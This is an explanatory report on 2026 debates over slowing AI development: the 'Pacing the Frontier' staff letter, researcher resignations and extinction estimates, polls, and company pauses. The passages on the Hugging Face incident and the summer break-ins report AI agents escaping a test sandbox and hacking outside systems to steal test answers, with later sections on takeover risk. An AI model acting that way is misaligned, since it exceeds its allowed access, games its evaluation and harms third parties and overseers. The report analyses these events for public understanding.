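In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter released on 28 July, staff at the companies closest to automating AI research asked the US government to help find ways to slow it down. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Its website soon listed 1,171, and a later copy of the site lists 1,386. Narayanan accepts that automated research might prove his forecast of gradual change wrong.

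### What the signatories asked for

The signatories wrote that leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that AI's abilities would grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said that society might need the option to slow AI development, but that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier ...".

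The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown, mention extinction, give a probability or say what should trigger a slowdown. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that they left the pacing mechanisms undefined. These could range from inspections of data centres to a cap on the computing power that companies use for automated research.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that these omissions were deliberate and wise, because they let people sign without accepting a particular view of the danger or believing that the time to act had come. Soares, who was less impressed, wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to "stop" before automated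 research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with the sentiment but thought that many fewer people would have signed if the letter had included the word "stop".

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a serious security incident. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two of its models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that reconstructing the break-in involved 17,600 actions by the agent over two and a half days, and says the incident was almost certainly the letter's main catalyst. Anthropic had already called, on 4 June, for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's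 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Who signed, and what share of the staff

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the smaller company Thinking Machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's co-founders also signed, as did Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Many others were ordinary researchers and engineers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added their names later. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, the owner of xAI, conspicuously absent.

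OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees were not defying management by signing it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures on the first evening by its number of employees on LinkedIn. LinkedIn's totals include non-researchers such as salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed could be much higher. The last column shows that share if half of each company's staff did research and every signatory were a researcher.

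| Company | Signatories counted | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of all staff | Share of researchers, if half of staff do research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 8.3% |

If only a quarter of Anthropic's staff did research, its figure would be 39%. The signature counts are also rough, because Trask searched the web page for each company's name, which may have counted people twice if they also left a comment. Some signatories listed under "Google" may not work at DeepMind.

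These figures show roughly how many people were willing to support the request publicly on the first day, but not what the other 96% thought. Some of them may never have seen the letter, and others may have agreed but preferred not to sign. The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic employees could sign alongside their chief executive, which makes signing safer and perhaps harder to refuse. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg complained on the day of publication that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026).

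### Their reasons

In their published comments, signatories disagreed about the danger and about when to act. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to build self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

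Others raised specific concerns. Dawn Song of Meta pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. A Google DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic decisions about the pace of progress, which would require companies to tell the public more about their most advanced models.

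Some had been surprised by the speed of progress. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who was already uneasy about AI in 2017, called the recent pace "a shock", even after three years of testing what AI can do. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder to find.

As in 2023, people who would give very different odds of extinction could sign the same text. The letter is better evidence that many company staff expect AI research to speed up soon than of how likely they think extinction is. That expectation fits what Field and colleagues heard in interviews a year earlier.

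### A ban, a delay and an option to slow down

Two other proposals from the same period went much further. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction listed possible human extinction among the concerns. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Hinton, Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser.

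The AI Futures Project published its proposal, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), on 9 July 2026, less than three weeks before the company staff's letter. The proposal is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the full scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies publish their research, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders. Each side can make sure that new AI computers are destroyed if the deal collapses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

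| | *Statement on Superintelligence* | *AI 2040* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Almost 65,000 people from many walks of life | Six authors | More than 1,100 company staff at first |
| Request | A ban on superintelligence | A US–China deal to delay it | Tools that could slow automated AI research |
| When development would slow | When the ban takes effect | When the deal takes effect | Only if someone later decides to use the tools |
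| Extinction | Mentioned in the introduction | Mentioned openly | Not mentioned |

The other two plans would also need much of the preparation that the company staff requested. China and the United States would each have little reason to accept a ban or a delay unless they could verify that the other's data centres were complying. People who want a ban and people who hope never to slow down can therefore both support work on verification, though they would later disagree about whether to use it.

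### Did the milder wording win people over?

There is some evidence that the letter won signatures that a call for a pause would not have. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who opposes stopping AI development, called it "the first of this sort of letter that I find meaningfully reasonable", because the signatories were asking government to do something the labs couldn't do alone. McCoy would probably not have signed a call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

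Earlier signatures complicate this explanation. Amodei, Song, Legg and Sutskever had all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in May 2023, so the word "extinction" had not deterred them. Avoiding the word "pause" may have mattered more, since the leading companies' executives did not sign the March 2023 letter. But that letter called for an immediate halt, while this one called only for preparation, so the two differ in policy as well as framing.

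Hinton, who had opposed the 2023 pause, signed the much stronger call for a ban in 2025. The Future of Life Institute also counted researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among that call's supporters. Mild wording was therefore not the only thing that could attract support.

The July letter also came after three years of rapid progress and a week after the Hugging Face disclosure. Someone who refused to sign a letter in 2023 but signed this one may have been responding to those events rather than to the word "pace". Only staff at frontier companies could sign, which excluded most of the best-known people who had rejected earlier letters. The letter therefore doesn't show whether the same wording would persuade Andrew Ng or a data scientist at a bank.

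### "They could just stop"

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky asked why the signatories needed the government. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote. The AI Daily Brief reports that similar complaints came from inside Google DeepMind. Samira Khan accused the signatories of signalling moral superiority without understanding the problem or doing anything about it.

The signatories' answer is a version of what Axios calls the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company is one point better off racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3. A government could change this by checking that both slow down and penalising any company that doesn't. Penington also pointed to competition law, which could make it risky for rivals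 to agree on a slowdown among themselves.

This reasonably explains why a company might not stop alone, but not why such influential executives offered no draft agreement. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who signed the letter, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now slow the improvement of their models' abilities.

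### Rivals, openness and China

Other critics repeated the suspicion from 2023 that the big laboratories wanted rules to protect their position. The policy analyst Adam Thierer thought it outrageous that the two leading companies wanted Washington to seek limits on a whole industry. Suhail, another critic, would rather regulate a laboratory that releases an unsafe model than regulate everyone else. A limit on only the most advanced models would give smaller companies time to catch up, but other rules could help the leaders. The signatories did not specify a mechanism, which made the suspicion hard to answer.

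Four days before the letter appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a rival letter signed by 25 companies in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argued that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Huang and Zuckerberg as worried that a few gatekeepers will control AI, and Amodei and the supporters of pacing as worried that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

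The two letters don't directly contradict each other, and OpenAI supported both. A government could let people share existing models while limiting how quickly companies build stronger ones. The policies would conflict if an open model became good enough to automate AI research, because nobody could recall it and any group with enough computers could use it to keep building stronger models.

Securing China's participation is a harder problem. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The signatories had requested an international effort for this reason, and Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Sutskever wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. None of this shows that China would agree, and China's commerce ministry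 had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" the day before the letter came out.

### The US government

The Trump administration had argued that international rules on AI would hold the United States back against China, but it was already intervening at home. It restricted Anthropic's models in June and then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Mowshowitz thinks the signatories mentioned existing work on monitoring model releases to make their request look like an extension of current policy. Altman said he had talked with the White House about the need to pace AI as models became more capable.

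By September, the argument had moved on to slowing down immediately. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, gave a sharper answer that month, telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted legal liability for harmful products, rather than a system of government approval, to keep companies careful. Liability can make a company more cautious about a product that might injure customers, but it protects less well against a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave no court to hear the case. An American lawsuit would also do little to restrain a laboratory in China.

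On 29 September, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Such cooperation could ease the pressure the signatories described, but only if each company could check that its rivals were slowing down too.

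## Resignations and public warnings from AI company researchers, September to December 2026

On 8 September 2026, three weeks before the White House announced its accord with the industry, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. Within 90 minutes, a senior colleague replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10%. Other current and former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon joined in. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter written by company staff in July, had left out extinction, but several of these people discussed it openly.

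### The resignation

Coxon resigned at the end of a busy week for OpenAI, described in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a leap towards AGI. On 6 September, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

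Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints his main posts. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and denied that this was a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear.

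He warned about future systems, expecting AI that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The next evening he told CNN that today's models scared him less than the idea of AI making itself more intelligent. This concern is close to the decisive account of catastrophe, in which one system gets so far ahead that nobody can correct it.

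### Who said what

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. His post drew 40.2 million views, compared with 24.1 million for the post he was answering.

News reports soon conflated the two men's statements. Sputnik's *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), a Chinese-language story from a Russian state news agency, attributed a 10% estimate to two Anthropic employees. In the posts that Zeteo reprinted, only Hubinger gave a number, and it was "more than" 10%. Not every warning was about extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei and others. In the quote, Christiano warns of an irreversible loss of control, which people might survive.

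The table lists the claims separately. Nanda's claim comes from a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports the statement Christiano made in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto.

| Person and role | Date (2026) | Outcome | Probability | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
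| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher leaving Anthropic | 8 September | AI "could kill us all" | None given | By the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | 8 September | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | 9 September | Human extinction | 10% is a reasonable estimate | None reported |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Reported 10 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | "The very near term" |
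| Neel Nanda, research scientist at Google DeepMind | Reported 29 September | Human extinction | At least 10% | None reported |
| Paul Christiano | November | AI takeover | "High risk" | Next three years |

Hubinger's and Nanda's estimates may be quite different, although the two seem to agree. Hubinger's covers ten years, whereas someone could agree with Nanda's figure, which he called "ridiculously high", and think that most of the danger lies after 2050.

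Hubinger's estimate is also much higher than the median from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which was a 2% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least five times that probability to a worse outcome in less than half the time.

Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low, Common Dreams reported. Nearly all of his 10% must therefore come from systems not yet built, so it depends on how soon they arrive as well as how dangerous they are. A total risk of 10% could mean a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and about a 17% chance that it then kills everyone, or a 20% chance that it arrives and a 50% chance that it kills everyone. A sceptic who expects slow progress can agree with Hubinger about how dangerous superintelligence would be and still give a far lower number for the next decade.

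Coxon's "could" is harder to compare with anything, because it fits almost any probability.

### Did their colleagues agree?

Coxon's claim was partly about what other people in the industry believe, and several of them responded. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers" and wrote that there was not yet a viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would readily give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

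Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what probability to put on "literal extinction", but he saw several ways AI could go badly for humanity and called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

These replies are good evidence that Coxon did not invent the fear, but poor evidence of how common it is. Zeteo listed nine people, including Coxon, while for the July letter Andrew Trask counted more than 26,000 people on LinkedIn who worked for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Staff who thought Coxon was wrong may have seen little point in arguing with a viral post. Hubinger and Turner worked on safety, so many of the colleagues they know best probably do too. Coxon's testimony is useful because he worked on making models more capable, but he may also have talked most to people who shared his worries. An anonymous survey of one company's whole research staff, with a defined event and date,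 would be much better evidence than more posts.

On 29 September, the safety non-profit Palisade Research released videos of current and former AI company researchers. Nanda gave his estimate in one of them. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, said the laboratories were racing each other "kind of blindfolded" and that it was anybody's guess whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or "maybe all dead". He was expressing deep uncertainty, which is different from giving a high p(doom).

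The people in the videos said their employers celebrated staff who built new models more than staff who urged caution. A year earlier, company researchers had told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the risks. The two accounts can both be true, since a company can welcome discussion of a danger and still promote the people who ship products. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, complained instead that teams were becoming more cut off from each other, which made it harder to influence the technology's direction.

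### The summer's break-ins

The warnings came after a series of incidents in which AI models entered real companies' systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

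People who were already worried saw these events as confirmation. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that until the attack he would have opposed forcing laboratories to slow down, because it was too early and the tools for doing so were poor, and would instead have asked companies to move staff and money into safety work. In September, Amodei warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of computers. He had in mind billions of dollars of damage, according to Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), so he was describing a serious disaster far short of extinction.

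A sceptic can read the same incidents as ordinary security failures. Somebody connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, and a model trained to break into computers did so. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Narayanan and Kapoor had long recommended giving a program only the access its task requires, and better-isolated tests would have prevented much of the trouble.

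The configuration error doesn't fully explain the incidents, however. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. A careful human tester who noticed signs of a real company's network would have stopped to ask. The incidents are therefore fairly strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes violate limits their developers intended. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test, and people found out and responded.

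### Objections from people in the field

ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, as saying that arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe "don't really hold water", are "sci-fi", and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". Guerrero-Saade has dealt with a frontier company as a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. Studying computer attacks for a living also makes Guerrero-Saade well placed to judge what a break-in shows.

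The objection has some force because the warners struggled to describe how AI would kill everyone. Coxon himself wrote that he needed to work on this and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Tim van Erven had made a similar complaint about the AI Impacts survey. The usual defence is that people can't predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. That may be true, but outsiders then have no steps to check and must rely mostly on their trust in the person giving the warning.

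Research on particular scenarios gives the sceptics some support. In a 2025 report summarised in the Associated Press story, the research organisation RAND concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. RAND warned that this could change if militaries built AI into their decisions about launching weapons, or if AI gained unauthorised access. It thought that recent progress might transform the design of pathogens for biological weapons, but it still pictured people planning and carrying out the attack.

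RAND's findings weaken the idea that existing AI could destroy humanity by itself. They are less reassuring about people using AI to kill on a huge scale, which the Associated Press story says many researchers see as the real danger. Scribner likewise lists misuse and loss of control as the two broad paths to catastrophe. A practitioner can dismiss the idea of AI going rogue and still fear that someone will use it to engineer a virus, as many respondents to the University College London survey may have done when they named misuse.

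Guerrero-Saade also suggested that frontier laboratories are tempted to talk of doom because it helps them recruit "certain types of folks". This more specific version of the argument from company self-interest is plausible, since someone who believes that AI might end the world may want to work where the decisions happen. But the same belief led Coxon to resign, so it can also lead staff to leave. The recruitment motive also explains a company's public messages better than it explains why an employee would accuse that company of gambling with people's lives.

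Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and critic of the industry, compared the warnings with the companies' lobbying. He said technology companies had long said one thing while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite", and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI's lobbying is good evidence against taking a company's stated concern at face value, because an audit would not force the company to stop building anything. It doesn't count against individual researchers, who don't control the lobbying budget. OpenAI's Dean Ball answered that the company was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, which no government yet required.

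Sceptics who expected slower progress could disagree with the warnings without questioning anyone's sincerity. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected the pace of change to depend on people and organisations. Their forecast and Hubinger's differ mainly over how much a laboratory can achieve before it needs the rest of the world to cooperate. Some entrepreneurs, unlike Coxon, saw self-improvement as an opportunity. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* mentions a start-up called Recursive, whose founders advertise "safe, self-improving superintelligence" as their goal.

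### Leaving, staying and slowing down

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but not about their employer. Coxon thought Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly and left. Hubinger stayed. He thought it was "trying its best", although he said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. People who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about whether to work at a leading laboratory. Some may think that other companies will build superintelligence anyway, so the world is safer with careful people inside the leading laboratories, while others may think that working at one adds to the danger because each laboratory's progress pushes the others to go faster.

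Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, rejected the companies' main excuse for not slowing down. He told Reuters that they were "overplaying" how far this was purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Amodei and Sam Altman had both endorsed a slower pace that month, yet their companies launched new models in September. OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one.

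The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the government's answer on the day Coxon resigned. "We can't pause," he said, because China would not, and if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". Chinese critics were equally suspicious of American motives, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* noted that China was calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic". In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, also thought in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

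### What other researchers did next

Self-improving AI became a much more common research subject that autumn. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* credits Coxon's post with bringing the question to a broader audience. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports a search of arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a similar phrase in the title or abstract. The search found 16 from the first half of 2026, 13 from July, 18 from August, 51 from September and 55 from the first seventeen days of October. The rate rose from about one paper every two days in August to more than three a day in October.

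The rise shows that researchers were paying more attention to the idea, but not that they agreed with it, since a paper that uses the phrase may be criticizing the idea or describing a modest software tool. Coxon also doesn't explain the whole rise. Researchers who posted a paper in early September had probably started it weeks before, and OpenAI's announcements that month gave researchers other reasons to be interested. *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported that AI pioneers and executives warned on 28 September that the world was not ready for an "intelligence explosion". The same week, researchers including Pachocki and an Anthropic co-founder published a paper urging policymakers to look into how companies were building self-improving models.

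In a survey reported on 7 November, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The survey may not show that the wider field had come round to the warners' view, because it is not clear who sponsored it, how many researchers answered, how the organisers chose them or exactly what they asked.

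The result's significance depends on who was surveyed and how the question was worded. A majority for slowing down would be no surprise if the organisers recruited people through safety workshops, but it would be one of the most important results in this debate if they drew a random sample of researchers who had published at large conferences and most of them replied. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two different policies. A total of 55% could mean that 50% wanted slower progress and 5% wanted a halt, or that the two had equal support. Without details of the sample and the wording, the result can't support a claim that most AI researchers now want a slowdown, let alone show how many of them expect extinction.

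### What the public thought

Many Americans were worried about human extinction from AI before these resignations and warnings. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. People can fear AI and still use it, much like the researchers who give extinction a 5% chance and continue their work.

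Public First polled Americans for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation. The figures below come from Sputnik, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) summarises them similarly. The results on the speed of AI development come from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

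| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First, September 2026 | How great the risk of AI destroying humanity is | 17% almost certain to happen; 46% large or moderate risk; 15% small risk; 7% no risk |
| Public First, September 2026 | Whether to pause more advanced AI | 48% pause; 31% continue |
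| Public First, September 2026 | Safety or America's lead in AI | 43% would accept falling behind; 37% would take risks to lead |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

In the Public First poll, 78% of respondents saw at least some risk, and this is the figure most likely to appear in a headline. Comparing it with the 53% from 2025 does not show that fear rose by 25 points, because the 78% includes people who thought the risk was small. They would probably not have told YouGov that the destruction of humanity was likely.

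CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also concerned about jobs but optimistic about scientific advances. Public First's finding of 48% support for a pause doesn't contradict this, because a pause is temporary and people answer differently when a poll offers a middle option.

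In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly the same share said so about protecting workers. People evidently still cared about their jobs after a month of headlines about extinction, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that one fear need not displace the other. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

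Public opinion can influence what governments do, but it is weak evidence about the danger. Most respondents know about frontier models only from the news and using chatbots. Their answers about extinction also depend heavily on wording, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed.

### The companies' decisions in November

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

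The report doesn't give a number for "many", and an unsafe release might not risk extinction, since a model could be too dangerous to publish only because criminals would use it. But the fears it describes were about systems that already existed and that these employees could examine, which makes the report easier to check than a forecast about superintelligence, at least for anyone the companies allow to test the models.

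Six days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

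In the argument over whether a company can slow down alone, the delay supports Irving and the critics who had told the July signatories to just stop, because Anthropic did not wait for a treaty or a promise from its rivals. But the step was small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company that can withstand a six-week delay may not be able to withstand a year-long one, since the prisoner's dilemma becomes more severe as the delay gets longer.

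OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

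Such a limit needs a measure of ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate, and companies already track it during training. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he raised serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable, and that developers could easily game it. A limit based on it would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text.
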